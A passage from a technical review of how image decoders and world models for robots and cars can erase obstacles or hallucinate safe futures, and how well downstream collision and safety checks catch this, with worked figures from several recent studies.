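Squared error counts every pixel equally, so an object's weight in the loss is proportional to its area in the image. An 8 by 8 pixel obstacle fills 64 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 image, or 0.39%. A 10 cm object appears this large from 2.5 m away when the focal length is 200 pixels.

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

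$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels, and a higher score is better. Suppose the obstacle differs from the floor behind it by 0.3, and the decoder paints floor in its place but gets every other pixel exactly right. The error is $0.0039 \times 0.3^2 = 0.00035$, and the PSNR is 34.5 dB. The table compares this with other pictures, including two of Bansal and colleagues' results converted to PSNR.

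| Decoded picture | Mean squared error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect except that the obstacle is missing | 0.00035 | 34.5 dB |
| Obstacle present, every pixel off by 0.019 | 0.00035 | 34.5 dB |
| Block-pushing decoder on fresh frames | 0.00128 | 28.9 dB |
| The average TwoRooms frame, output every time | 0.00193 | 27.1 dB |

An error of 0.019 is about five steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and most people would not notice it. The picture in the last row never changes, so it can't show where the agent is, but it still scores 27 dB.

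The block-pushing decoder's average error is more than three times the error that erasing the obstacle would add. If leaving out an obstacle of this size let such a decoder cut the rest of its error by a little over a quarter, training would favour leaving it out.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and has a maximum of 1, does little better here. If the pixels of the scene have a standard deviation of 0.2, the whole-image formula with its usual constants gives about 0.996 for the picture without the obstacle. In their 2024 paper on foundation world models, Mao and colleagues criticise both MSE and SSIM because they summarise the whole image rather than the objects that matter. Moving a car by a few pixels hardly changes either score, but it can determine whether the car collides.

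Their replacement uses a segmentation model to find the objects in the real and predicted images, then measures the distance between each object's true and predicted centres. This catches the car that moved. It doesn't cover missing objects or "ghost" objects that exist only in the prediction, which Mao and colleagues leave for future work. It also misses errors in size that leave the centre unchanged. If the decoder shrinks a 0.6 m box to half its width around the same centre, the near face moves 0.15 m away from the robot, changing a margin of −0.05 m to +0.1 m.

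In LeWAM's block-pushing rollouts, the distractors (objects irrelevant to the task) are almost completely absent from the decoded frames. In a task where a robot arm lifts a block, the distractor blocks are either missing or in the wrong place, and the preprint attributes the misplaced ones to the decoder. Omitting the distractors may not hurt a planner that only has to push a T-shaped block to its goal, but the robot can still hit them.

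### Sharp pictures can contain invented detail

Engineers can also train a decoder to output realistic pictures, usually by adding a loss that penalises images a second network can distinguish from real ones. Blau and Michaeli proved that this has a cost in accuracy. They separate two properties of a restored image:

- Distortion is the average difference between the output and the true image, by whatever measure the engineer prefers.
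- Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images, regardless of what the true image was.

The best possible judge, who has to tell outputs from real images, succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d_{TV}$. Here $d_{TV}$ is the distance between the two distributions of images, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If $Y$ is the degraded data, $X$ the true image and $\hat X$ the restored one, the best perceptual quality available at a given distortion $D$ is

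$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D,$$

where $d$ measures the gap between the two distributions (lower means more realistic) and $\Delta$ measures the difference between two images. Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and that for most common choices of $d$ it is convex. At the limit, more realism therefore costs accuracy, and the last improvements in realism cost the most. The result holds for every distortion measure, so a better measure doesn't remove the conflict, although it may reduce it.

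They also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge small photographs, and none came close to being best at both realism and accuracy. The most realistic algorithms had root-mean-square errors nearly 1.4 times as large as those of the most accurate ones.

The theorem is about degraded photographs, but it also applies to latent states. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) applies it to decoders of compressed codes, where the conflict disappears only if the input can be reproduced perfectly from the code. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a later version that adds the size of the code as a third quantity. A decoder can't reproduce every frame exactly from a 192-number latent state, so the conflict applies to it.

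In the trolley example, a decoder that outputs 1/3 in each of the three cells has a total squared error of $(2/3)^2 + 2 \times (1/3)^2 = 2/3$. A perfectly realistic decoder instead picks one of the three possible scenes at random and outputs it sharply. It is exactly right one time in three and otherwise gets two cells wrong, for an error of 2, so its expected error is 4/3. Blau and Michaeli prove that any decoder that samples from the correct distribution of possible images has exactly double the expected squared error of one that outputs their average. This doubling lowers PSNR by about 3 dB, which may be why the sharper pictures seem worth the extra error.

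The effect on a safety check depends on the robot's footprint. If the footprint covers all three cells, every sampled picture shows a collision, so the sharp decoder avoids the error caused by the 0.5 threshold. If it covers only one cell and the trolley will stop there, two out of three sampled pictures show the trolley elsewhere and empty floor under the robot. The blurred map has a value of 1/3 in that cell, so a low enough threshold would detect the collision.

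A decoder can produce perfectly realistic images without using the latent state at all. Blau and Michaeli note that an algorithm could ignore its input and return a random natural image, and nobody could tell its outputs from real ones. In a warehouse, such a decoder could always return a real photograph of some other corridor. Sharpness is therefore no evidence of accuracy, and an engineer who finds the decoded frames convincing has learned little about whether the box is in the right place.

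Later work connects this to hallucinations, realistic details that aren't in the true scene. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as the spread of the true images that remain possible given the data. They prove that a restoration with perfect perceptual quality has an error of at least twice that uncertainty. Intuitively, the error is then the difference between two independent draws, the true scene and the invented one, so their spreads add. The bound also rises more steeply with realism in higher dimensions, which is discouraging for images.

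Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, attribute false details more to the data than to any particular network. A decoder can add a false detail and still match its input only if that detail is almost invisible in the input. In a world model, if a corridor with a post and one without give nearly the same latent state, a decoder that draws one correctly will probably get the other wrong. The paper provides algorithms that estimate how much scenes with the same measurement can differ. These algorithms need a known model of how scenes turn into measurements, and the paper tests them on handwritten digits, medical scans and satellite images, so using them on a learned encoder would take more work. An easy way to try the basic idea is to search recorded frames for pairs with almost identical latent states and check whether an obstacle is present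 in only one.

Iagaru and colleagues also cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, an AI reconstruction method for faster MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated scans, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of them. Some of these artifacts could be mistaken for disease.

Standard scores don't reliably reveal such errors. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artifacts, which people can often spot in the image, from plausible details that only a comparison with the true image exposes. It notes that PSNR, LPIPS (a measure of how similar an image looks to a reference) and FID (a measure of how realistic a set of images is) don't directly measure whether visible details are true. A planner has no true image to compare with, because the future hasn't happened yet. Invented empty floor is more dangerous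 than an invented obstacle, because it can cause a crash instead of some extra replanning.

### Weighting the loss towards objects

The obvious remedy for lost obstacles is to give their pixels more weight in the training loss. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) find the important pixels by blanking one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the robot's controller changes its action. They give pixels that affect the action more weight in the squared error. A second loss penalises any difference between the controller's action on the decoded image and on the real one. Their decoder takes the physical state directly and has no learned latent state, so their results apply only partly to latent world models.

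On a simulated braking car and three simple control tasks, their decoder had 3.2 to 16.6 times lower image error than a conditional GAN, a generator trained for realism that also takes random noise as input. The controller's actions on the decoder's images were also 1.6 to 16.9 times closer to its actions on real images than its actions on the GAN's images were. The decoder differs from the GAN in several ways, and the ablation covers the second loss and the removal of the noise but not the weighting, so the results don't show how much the weighting contributed.

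Geng and colleagues tested the second loss on MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill. When they raised the loss's strength from zero to the maximum, the image error grew about sixfold, but the gap between the simulated and the real trajectory fell from 3.07% to 0.06% of the state range. They warn that at maximum strength the decoder fits the given controller instead of the camera.

Weights taken from the controller are badly suited to a safety check. If the controller overlooks an obstacle, blanking it doesn't change the controller's output, so the obstacle gets the lowest weight and the decoder can learn to leave it out. Those are the cases where an independent check would be most useful. It would make more sense to base the weights on what the check measures, such as the near faces of boxes.

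*EVEWorld* (2026), a preprint on video models for robots that handle objects, uses a simpler scheme in which pixels around the arm and the object count three times as much as the others. A finer scheme with five levels between 0.5 and 6 did about as well on average. A threefold mask limited to the object's path and its start and end positions was more sensitive to errors in locating the object, because mistakes also occurred near the gripper and along the arm's route. Tripling the weight of the 8 by 8 obstacle would only raise its share of the total from 0.39% to about 1.2%, and matching the rest of the image would take a weight of 255.

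Other systems instead reconstruct less of the scene. *StarWM* (2026) guides reconstruction with learned attention, a map of which regions matter, and it clearly outperformed reconstruction-based models when the background was full of visual distractions. The map has only 8 by 8 cells, which can be too coarse for tiny objects, according to the paper. In a 128 by 128 image, our obstacle would fill a quarter of one cell. The decoder in *TaskSense* (2026) reconstructs only the attended regions, so that the latent state doesn't store irrelevant detail. If the attention skips a parked trolley, the training target doesn't contain the trolley either, so the decoder isn't penalized for omitting it. These methods save capacity for control but may make the decoded image less suitable for a safety check.

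### Diffusion decoders and repeated samples

Diffusion decoders address blur. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares one with a decoder trained on squared error. The squared-error decoder predicts the average of the possible images, while the diffusion decoder can represent several separate possibilities and reconstructs the originals far more faithfully. But an autoencoder's encoder and decoder learn together, whereas a post-hoc decoder can't influence what a frozen world model stores, so it has to fill in any missing information.

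*RoboJEPA* (2026) encodes only one of every four video frames and deliberately uses its diffusion decoder to generate the three in between. A rollout with five predicted latent states per second thus becomes a smooth video of 20 frames per second. The stated purpose is to visualise predictions, and the design is sensible for that. A clearance test on widely spaced steps can miss a crossing cyclist, but running it on all 20 frames would only make it look four times finer. The decoder filled in the motion in 15 of those frames, so they add no information from the world model.

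A check that uses a diffusion decoder is less likely to miss an obstacle if it draws several images from the same latent state. In the trolley example, a single sample misses a trolley in the robot's cell two times in three. If the check rejects the plan when any of ten samples shows a collision, it misses the trolley $(2/3)^{10}$ of the time, or 1.7%. This assumes that the decoder has learned the right probabilities. Decoding also takes ten times as long.

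### Uncertainty estimates for each pixel

Repeated samples also provide an uncertainty estimate, which is the main defence against invented detail. High variance in a pixel across the samples marks content that the latent state doesn't determine. The variance adds nothing to a well-calibrated occupancy map, because the standard deviation of a cell with occupancy probability $p$ is just $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.47 for the trolley's cells. It is more useful for images, because a single sharp image doesn't show which details are uncertain.

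Iagaru and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because the variance is reliable only if the samples stay within the true distribution of images. Without a guarantee of that, a hallucination can appear as a high-confidence feature. For example, if the training footage almost always shows a clear corridor, all ten samples may show empty floor where the trolley stands, and the variance there would be zero.

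Conformal prediction is a more careful alternative that uses labelled examples to turn a model's outputs into ranges that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Cohen and colleagues describe versions for restored images, including masks that highlight uncertain regions. The guarantee holds for data like the calibration examples, so calibrating on encoded latents would tell an engineer little about predicted ones. An engineer could instead calibrate on rollouts of recorded drives, which include the real later frames for comparison. Ranges for individual pixels would still not show whether the trolley is certainly somewhere under the robot or only possibly there. Cohen and colleagues mention one method that accounts for the relationships between pixels, which is closer to what a footprint test needs.

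## Do predicted futures show the collisions that would really happen?

Even a perfect decoder can only show the future that the dynamics model predicted. If that prediction is wrong, the clearance test measures distances in a scene that will never happen, even if the frames are sharp and the detector identifies the objects in them correctly. The dangerous case is a model that predicts a safe outcome when a crash is about to happen.

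The training data for driving models can bias them against predicting collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observes that datasets such as nuScenes contain almost no collisions. Collisions are rare, nobody can safely stage them in large numbers, and the people driving the recording cars brake or steer to avoid them. Even the dangerous moments that are recorded nearly always end safely. The preprint calls this survivorship bias, because a model trained on these recordings learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases without a crash.

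### A test on 100 real accidents

The researchers took 100 accident videos from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam footage, in which the camera car was involved in the collision. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. Each model received the camera frame at that point and the path the camera car actually drove, but nothing about how anyone else would move. It then generated 25 frames covering about four seconds. People labelled each generated video as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had produced it.

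Vista and GEM are published video world models for driving. The third model is the researchers' own, which they call a neutral world model. The table compares predictions that start half a second before impact with predictions for uneventful clips.

| Model | Collision predicted 0.5 s before a real one (100 scenes) | False collisions, routine dashcam clips (50) | False collisions, nuScenes clips (100) |
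|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

Vista and GEM predicted more collisions when the prediction started closer to the impact, but the share stayed low at all four starting points. Uncertainty about the distant future can't explain a 9% rate half a second before impact. A car at 50 km/h covers only 7 m in that time, so the other vehicle is usually close and in plain view.

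The researchers also sorted the collision-free videos at this last starting point by how the crash had disappeared:

- The camera car departs from the path it was given, for example by stopping early. This was the most common way for both Vista and GEM.
- The gap stops closing, because the other vehicle keeps pace with the car or the whole scene freezes or degrades.
- The other road user changes speed or direction and avoids the crash.
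- The other road user fades out of the picture.

The first two accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In one real recording, a van crosses the car's path and they collide side-on. In Vista's prediction the van vanishes, and in GEM's the car stops. In another recording, the car runs into the back of a slower one. In Vista's prediction the car in front matches the speed of the car behind, and in GEM's it accelerates away.

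Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. An engineer could estimate the camera's motion from the generated frames and compare it with the requested path, which would expose a car that stopped without being told to. Object tracking could flag a van that disappears in open view. But a lead car that wrongly speeds up looks like ordinary traffic, so the video alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

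### Training on accidents

The neutral world model is a video diffusion model, like Drive-WM, and the fix is mostly in its training data. The researchers combined 7,700 nuScenes clips with 7,939 from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show crashes. They repeated clips with turns five times because most recorded driving is straight. After that, crashes made up 41% of the training samples.

They also changed the loss to give other road users more weight. The new loss multiplies the squared error of each element of the latent video by

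$$W = 1 + q\,\bar{A},$$

where $q$ is 1 if the positions of the other road users are available for that frame and 0 otherwise. To get $\bar{A}$, the software draws the bounding boxes of the road users as a mask, encodes both the mask and an empty image, and squares the difference between the two latents. It then rescales the result so that its squares add up to 1 over the clip, separately for each channel of the latent. Unlike the controller-based weights of Geng and colleagues, these also favour a pedestrian that the controller overlooks.

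This formula adds little extra weight. If a vehicle covers 25 cells of the latent grid in all 25 frames and the difference is spread evenly, each of the 625 values is $1/\sqrt{625} = 0.04$, so the loss counts those cells 1.04 times instead of once. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the accident videos. The researchers tested the loss separately only on how closely a generated vehicle or pedestrian follows a prescribed motion. It helped, more for pedestrians than for vehicles, but that test doesn't show how much the loss contributed to the 86%.

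The 86% may also overestimate what a planner would get. The neutral world model receives the car's path as four positions, about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds into the clip. If the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions come after the crash. A car that has just hit something often stops or swerves abruptly, and a model trained on crash clips could learn to link such paths with collisions. A planner's candidate path does not contain this clue. The neutral world model also had the advantage of training on other MM-AU footage, although the test scenes came from a separate split.

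Adding so many crashes could have made the model predict them everywhere. The routine dashcam clips test for this because they look like the accident footage but end safely. The model predicted collisions in four of the 50 clips (8%), so it isn't simply reacting to the look of the footage. With so few clips, though, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 19%. Even with a false collision rate of 1%, a model with 86% recall would produce about 12 false alarms for every true one if one moment in 1,000 on the road leads to a crash.

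### Choosing a path from the predicted futures

The researchers then used the predicted videos to choose between candidate paths. A detector finds the road users in each generated frame, and the software estimates their distance from the bottom edge of each bounding box, with the same similar-triangles geometry as in the warehouse example. Each path gets a reward

$$R = S \cdot \frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 5P + 2C}{12},$$

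in which every term lies between 0 and 1. $P$ rewards appropriate progress and $C$ rewards smooth driving. TTC measures how long the car keeps more than 1 m of clearance, as a fraction of the four seconds. $S$ is the safety gate. It equals 1 if the clearance never falls to 0.5 m, and $0.5\,t_c/4$ if it first does so after $t_c$ seconds.

Suppose a path is perfectly smooth and makes full progress, but its clearance falls to 1 m after 1.8 seconds and to 0.5 m after 2 seconds. The fraction is 0.77 and the gate is 0.25, so the reward is 0.19. A cautious path with no close approach, a progress score of 0.2 and a comfort score of 0.5 has a reward of 0.58, so it ranks higher.

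The rule handles a problem with the warehouse camera, where the lower edge of a close object's bounding box falls outside the picture. If the bottom of a box reaches the lowest tenth of the image and the box is at least a quarter of the image high, the software tests whether the object could be within the 0.5 m zone, and if so records a close approach. But if no close approach is detected, the gate stays at 1, so the path isn't penalized for a van that the world model has erased.

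The progress term can make this worse. To decide whether the car should drive on or slow down, the software generates one more video in which the car simply continues. Slower paths earn more progress points if that video shows a conflict, and faster paths earn more if it doesn't. A model that misses real collisions therefore makes the dangerous path look safe and lowers the score of the braking path.

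In one recorded scene, a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a research van. With the neutral world model, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98. With Vista, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the system chose to drive on. The system used the same detector, thresholds and weights with both world models.

The larger test used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The researchers chose 200 scenes in which two existing driving policies proposed very different paths, one scoring above 0.9 on NAVSIM's official scale and the other below 0.2. The system had to pick one of the two paths in each scene.

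| How the path was chosen | Average NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Rewards from Vista's predictions | 0.637 |
| Rewards from the neutral world model's predictions | 0.783 |
| Always the better path | 0.959 |

Since the bad paths scored between 0 and 0.2, these averages imply that the system picked the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes with Vista and 77% to 82% with the neutral world model, compared with 50% for random choice. The neutral world model is clearly better, but the system still chose the failing path in about one scene in five when using it. These scenes are also unusually hard, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

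A small real-world test used the research van in six trials, in which someone pulled the dummy across the road on a cart. In 30 frames from before the crossing, where driving on was correct, Vista always chose correctly and the neutral world model chose correctly 90% of the time. In 30 frames from after the dummy had started to cross, the neutral world model always chose to brake, while Vista chose to brake only 30% of the time. The neutral world model's three mistakes were all choices to brake just before the crossing began. Frames from the same trial are much alike, so the 60 frames are closer to six observations than to 60. The van was also moving at only 2 to 4 metres per second.

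The neutral world model also takes about 23 seconds to generate a four-second video, so it can't yet run in a moving car. It uses a single forward camera and can't predict a conflict that develops outside that camera's view.

### Where the training data is thin

Missing crashes are one example of a wider problem. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video of 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, mazes and arcade games. The simulators provide the true outcome of any action. Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for an output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, and link each type to a stage of the model:

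- **Perceptual hallucination** happens before any prediction, when the encoder and decoder misrepresent the current frame. An unfamiliar maze may come back with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze.
- **Action-marginalised hallucination** means that the predicted next latent hardly depends on the action. To detect it, they shuffle the actions between examples, and count the actions as ignored if the prediction error grows by less than 10%.
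- **Scene-diverging hallucination** is an impossible event during a rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

All of these errors could occur in predictions for the warehouse robot. The first decoded frame might omit the box, the robot might appear to slow down regardless of the command, or the box might jump out of the way just before impact.

Hansen and Wang trace all three to gaps in the training data, and their test on ten unfamiliar tasks supports this. Before extra training, the predicted videos were 12.4 dB worse than repeating the last real frame. After further training on 50 new runs per task, collected by steering towards situations the model handled badly, they were 3.0 dB better than that baseline. The encoder and decoder needed the new data too. With 50 runs of random actions, retraining only the dynamics model left the videos 11.3 dB worse than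 the baseline, while retraining all the parts made them 2.7 dB better. Someone who adapts a world model to a new warehouse but keeps its encoder frozen could have the same problem.

The model also provides warning signals that need no labels. The simplest decodes a predicted latent $\hat z$, encodes the resulting picture again and measures how far the result has moved:

$$u_r = \|\hat z - \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\hat z))\|.$$

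The second signal measures how much the dynamics model's estimate still changes during the later denoising steps, and the third measures how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion in the scene.

On 9,000 held-out clips, each signal's correlation with rollout error had an absolute value of about 0.80. The evaluation also included AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one.

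| Warning signal | Model ignores the action | Rollout no better than a repeated frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip through decoder and encoder | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during denoising | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across random noise | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The signals are useful for spotting ignored actions. They detect diverging rollouts about as well as the amount of motion alone does, and the round trip does slightly worse. The scores are also aggregated by task, so they may mostly identify tasks the model handles badly rather than the moment a rollout goes wrong.

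The bigger concern for a collision check is that Hansen and Wang define a bad rollout using PSNR, which barely changes when a small obstacle disappears. An optimistic prediction may also fail to trigger the signals. A clean street without the van is an ordinary picture that should change little in the round trip, and if every noise sample leads to the same safe ending, the variance is low. *IMPLY* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that only test whether a model's outputs agree with each other, one of which passes a rollout in which nothing moves. Hansen and Wang tested their signals on simulated tasks, and say it is unknown whether the findings carry over to much larger models or real robot data.

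Data is especially scarce for actions that nobody took. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, built a simulated benchmark that gives the true outcomes of both the recorded action and an alternative. The direct predictions of two driving world models did not match the true outcomes of the alternatives. A planner needs these predictions because most of the plans it compares will never be carried out.

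### Objects that vanish or pass through each other

Robot arm data also has survivorship bias, because demonstrations mostly show successful work. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replays the recorded actions of a real robot or human hand in a world model and compares the predicted video with the real one. Its benchmark has 335 episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In the episodes operated by people, about 40% of the attempts fail, so a model that always predicts success gets many outcomes wrong. In one example, the gripper misses a piece of fruit but the predicted video shows it holding the fruit.

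Across seven models, Duan and colleagues found that the predicted arm could move correctly while the predicted objects did not. A check on the arm's joint angles may therefore be more reliable than one on its distance to objects. Predictions that were good over short spans also didn't reliably stay good over long episodes. For one robot, Duan and colleagues used training data with about 20% failed or poor attempts, for much the same reason that the neutral world model trains on crashes.

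*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng et al., 2026) counts specific physical errors in videos from 13 models across 300 robot tasks. The models receive a first frame and a written instruction, so the test doesn't show whether they follow low-level actions. The table gives the share of videos without each kind of error for four of the models.

| Model | Objects keep their number and identity | Nothing passes through anything else | Objects respond only to real contact |
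|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 94% | 99% | 85% |
| MiniMax H3 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| Cosmos 3 | 64% | 72% | 58% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 16% | 15% | 9% |

A separate model, trained on human ratings, assigned these scores. During training it tended to miss subtle errors, so Chu and colleagues gave those errors more weight. If the model still tends to miss them, the real shares are lower.

A geometric check still reports a collision when a predicted gripper passes through a mug, because the distance between them reaches zero, even though the prediction is physically impossible. If the mug vanishes from the prediction, the check can't detect a collision with it. In 36% of the videos from Cosmos 3, objects or robot arms appeared, disappeared or changed identity without explanation.

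Average scores can hide an object's brief disappearance. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for action-conditioned robot models, takes 20 frames from each video, compares them in ten pairs and deducts 10 points out of 100 for each inconsistent pair. A video in which an object is missing from only one sampled frame still scores 90, although a clearance test on that frame would not detect the object.

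### A perfect check on an optimistic future

Even with a perfect detector and collision rule, the check flags a crash only if the world model predicts one. With predictions starting half a second before impact, it would have passed 91 of the 100 accident scenes as safe with Vista, 88 with GEM and 14 with the neutral world model. A larger margin wouldn't reliably fix this. If the predicted video shows the car stopping 5 m short of the van, the scene still passes when the required clearance is raised from 0.5 m to 1 m.

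If Vista's misses were independent, drawing ten videos for each plan, like repeated samples from a diffusion decoder, would show at least one collision in 61% of the scenes. They probably aren't, because a model that has learned that dangerous moments end safely will tend to make the same error in each video. The accident test used one video per scene, so it can't show whether the misses are independent.

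The planner's search adds to the risk because it can exploit the model's errors. Suppose ten candidate plans would all lead to a crash, and the model has a 14% chance of missing each crash. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous plan passes is $1 - 0.86^{10}$, or about 78%. Plans in the same scene share many of the model's errors, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it would still be above 14% unless the model always missed either all ten crashes or none.

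Suppose the warehouse robot's training logs come from months of normal work, in which it always braked in time. A model trained on those logs may learn that the gap to a box stops closing at about 0.4 m. Given a plan that drives into the box at full speed, the model then predicts that the robot will slow down and stop 0.4 m away, so the plan passes the safety check. The world model needs recorded crashes in its training data, even though the hand-written safety rule does not. Crashes are easy to record for a slow robot, since it can drive into foam boxes.

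## How often does a check on decoded output call an unsafe future safe?

A classifier that labels fewer than 1 in 200 unsafe scenes as safe in real images can label more than half of them as safe in badly distorted predicted images. Mao and colleagues report this in the March 2026 version of their preprint *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*. Their classifiers are trained networks, so the study measures how much decoded inputs harm a learned check but doesn't test a geometric rule such as the warehouse robot's 0.3 m clearance.

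They use two scores. The missed-hazard rate is the share of unsafe cases that the check passes. It ignores safe cases, so a check that rejects everything scores a perfect 0%. The F1 score also counts false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac12(FP + FN)},$$

where $TP$ is the number of safe cases that pass, $FP$ the number of unsafe cases that pass, and $FN$ the number of safe cases that the check rejects. F1 can look excellent when the check is useless. If 97% of the test cases are safe, a check that passes everything has an F1 of 98% and misses every hazard.

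### The tasks and the ways of predicting safety

In each of the three tasks, a controller acts on camera images alone. The check predicts whether the system will be in a safe state a fixed number of steps later and does not affect the controller's actions.

- **Racing car:** a simulated car is safe while it is on the track surface.
- **Cart pole:** the pole is safe while it leans no more than 6 degrees from vertical. It can lean up to 48 degrees.
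- **Donkey Car:** a small physical car drives on a two-lane track and is safe while it stays in the right lane.

The simulators supply the true state for the racing car and the cart pole. For the Donkey Car, people labelled more than 10,000 images, which took 5 to 10 hours. Each label describes a single moment, so a car that leaves the track and returns before the forecast step counts as safe.

A direct predictor takes recent images and outputs a safety verdict without forecasting the scene. Other predictors forecast the future camera image and pass it to a classifier. A third group encodes each image as a latent state of 32 numbers and forecasts later latent states. A classifier can then judge those latents directly or judge images decoded from them. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), the predecessor of this study, decoded the forecast latents and classified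 the resulting images. This study defines its latent-forecasting predictors with a classifier that works on latents, and it compares image and latent classifiers in a separate test.

### The same classifiers on real and predicted images

Mao and colleagues collected 500 strongly distorted images per task from the models' predictions and labelled them by hand. A second set of 500 randomly chosen predictions mixes distorted and ordinary images in proportions that differ between tasks. The adapted classifier in the table is an image classifier that adjusts to each new image without labels. All figures are percentages.

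| Task | Classifier | F1, real | F1, distorted | Missed hazards, real | Missed hazards, distorted | Missed hazards, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Image | 99.56 | 63.94 | 0.42 | 52.78 | 23.53 |
| Racing car | Latent | 98.79 | 65.73 | 2.15 | 30.82 | 19.62 |
| Racing car | Adapted image | 97.13 | 81.65 | 0.62 | 7.07 | 4.37 |
| Cart pole | Image | 99.66 | 67.21 | 0.53 | 21.51 | 9.88 |
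| Cart pole | Latent | 99.67 | 69.14 | 0.61 | 18.34 | 7.69 |
| Cart pole | Adapted image | 99.06 | 76.52 | 1.34 | 16.72 | 10.03 |
| Donkey Car | Image | 96.20 | 93.03 | 2.69 | 18.25 | 6.05 |
| Donkey Car | Latent | 97.19 | 92.21 | 3.05 | 11.97 | 5.32 |
| Donkey Car | Adapted image | 96.05 | 94.14 | 3.21 | 9.15 | 5.42 |

The drop is largest for the racing car. The preprint doesn't report how many images in the distorted set were safe and how many were unsafe. If half were unsafe, the image classifier's two scores imply that it passed about 72% of the safe images and 53% of the unsafe ones, so a pass was only weak evidence that an image was safe. The mixed set is closer to what a running system would receive, and the classifier still missed almost a quarter of the hazards in it.

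The gaps are smaller on the other two tasks. For the Donkey Car, F1 falls only from 96.20% to 93.03%, but the missed-hazard rate grows almost sevenfold, so someone who looked only at F1 would overlook the harm from the distorted images.

Mao and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that latent classifiers outperform image classifiers on both scores. In all three tasks, the latent classifier missed fewer hazards than the image classifier on distorted images but more on real images. Its F1 on distorted images was about two points higher for the racing car and the cart pole and slightly lower for the Donkey Car. In their earlier study, they found that latent classifiers performed particularly poorly and concluded that the latent states failed to preserve information about safety.

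The hand labels also limit the test. People can judge only what a predicted image shows, so the test presumably measures whether the classifier classifies a distorted image as a person would. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the car stays on the track and the decoder draws this clearly, the test counts a "safe" verdict as correct even though the real car leaves the track.

Decoding seems to reduce accuracy even without a forecast. In the 2023 study, Mao and colleagues report that their racing-car classifier was right on 99.7% of real images. They also list an accuracy of 96.8% for the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together), which appears to be the classifier's accuracy on images that had been encoded and immediately decoded. If so, encoding and decoding raised the error rate from about 0.25% to 3.2%. They tried to prevent this by penalising the autoencoder during training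 whenever the classifier misjudged a decoded image, but accuracy was 96.7% with the penalty and 96.8% without it.

### Adapting the classifier without labels

The adaptation method makes several altered copies of each incoming image, for example by rotating, shearing or changing the colours. The classifier scores every copy, and the software averages the scores into one probability of safety, $\bar p$. A single training step then adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the entropy

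$$L = -\bar p \log \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p).$$

Entropy is highest at $\bar p = 0.5$, so the step pushes the average towards the answer it is already closer to. This helps when a distortion makes the classifier get the original image wrong but not most of the copies. If that answer is wrong, the step makes the classifier more confident in it.

On the racing car, the method cuts the missed-hazard rate on distorted images from 52.78% to 7.07%. On the cart pole, the rate falls only from 21.51% to 16.72%, and on the mixed images the adapted classifier missed slightly more hazards than the original. The rotations might be part of the reason. The cart pole's safety label depends on an angle of 6 degrees, so rotating a picture by 10 degrees can make a safe pole look unsafe. Mao and colleagues say the alterations preserve the image's content, but they don't say how large the rotations are.

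Adaptation also can't repair a wrong forecast. Mao and colleagues point out that it deals with images the decoder has distorted, but not with trajectories unlike any in the training data, for which they rely on calibrated probabilities.

### Errors grow with the horizon

The next test covers the whole pipeline, from past images to a verdict on whether a later step is safe. Mao and colleagues compared four direct predictors with four that forecast latent states. The table shows the lowest and highest missed-hazard rates among the eight.

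| Task | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (60, 120, 180 steps) | 17–29% | 24–39% | 34–54% |
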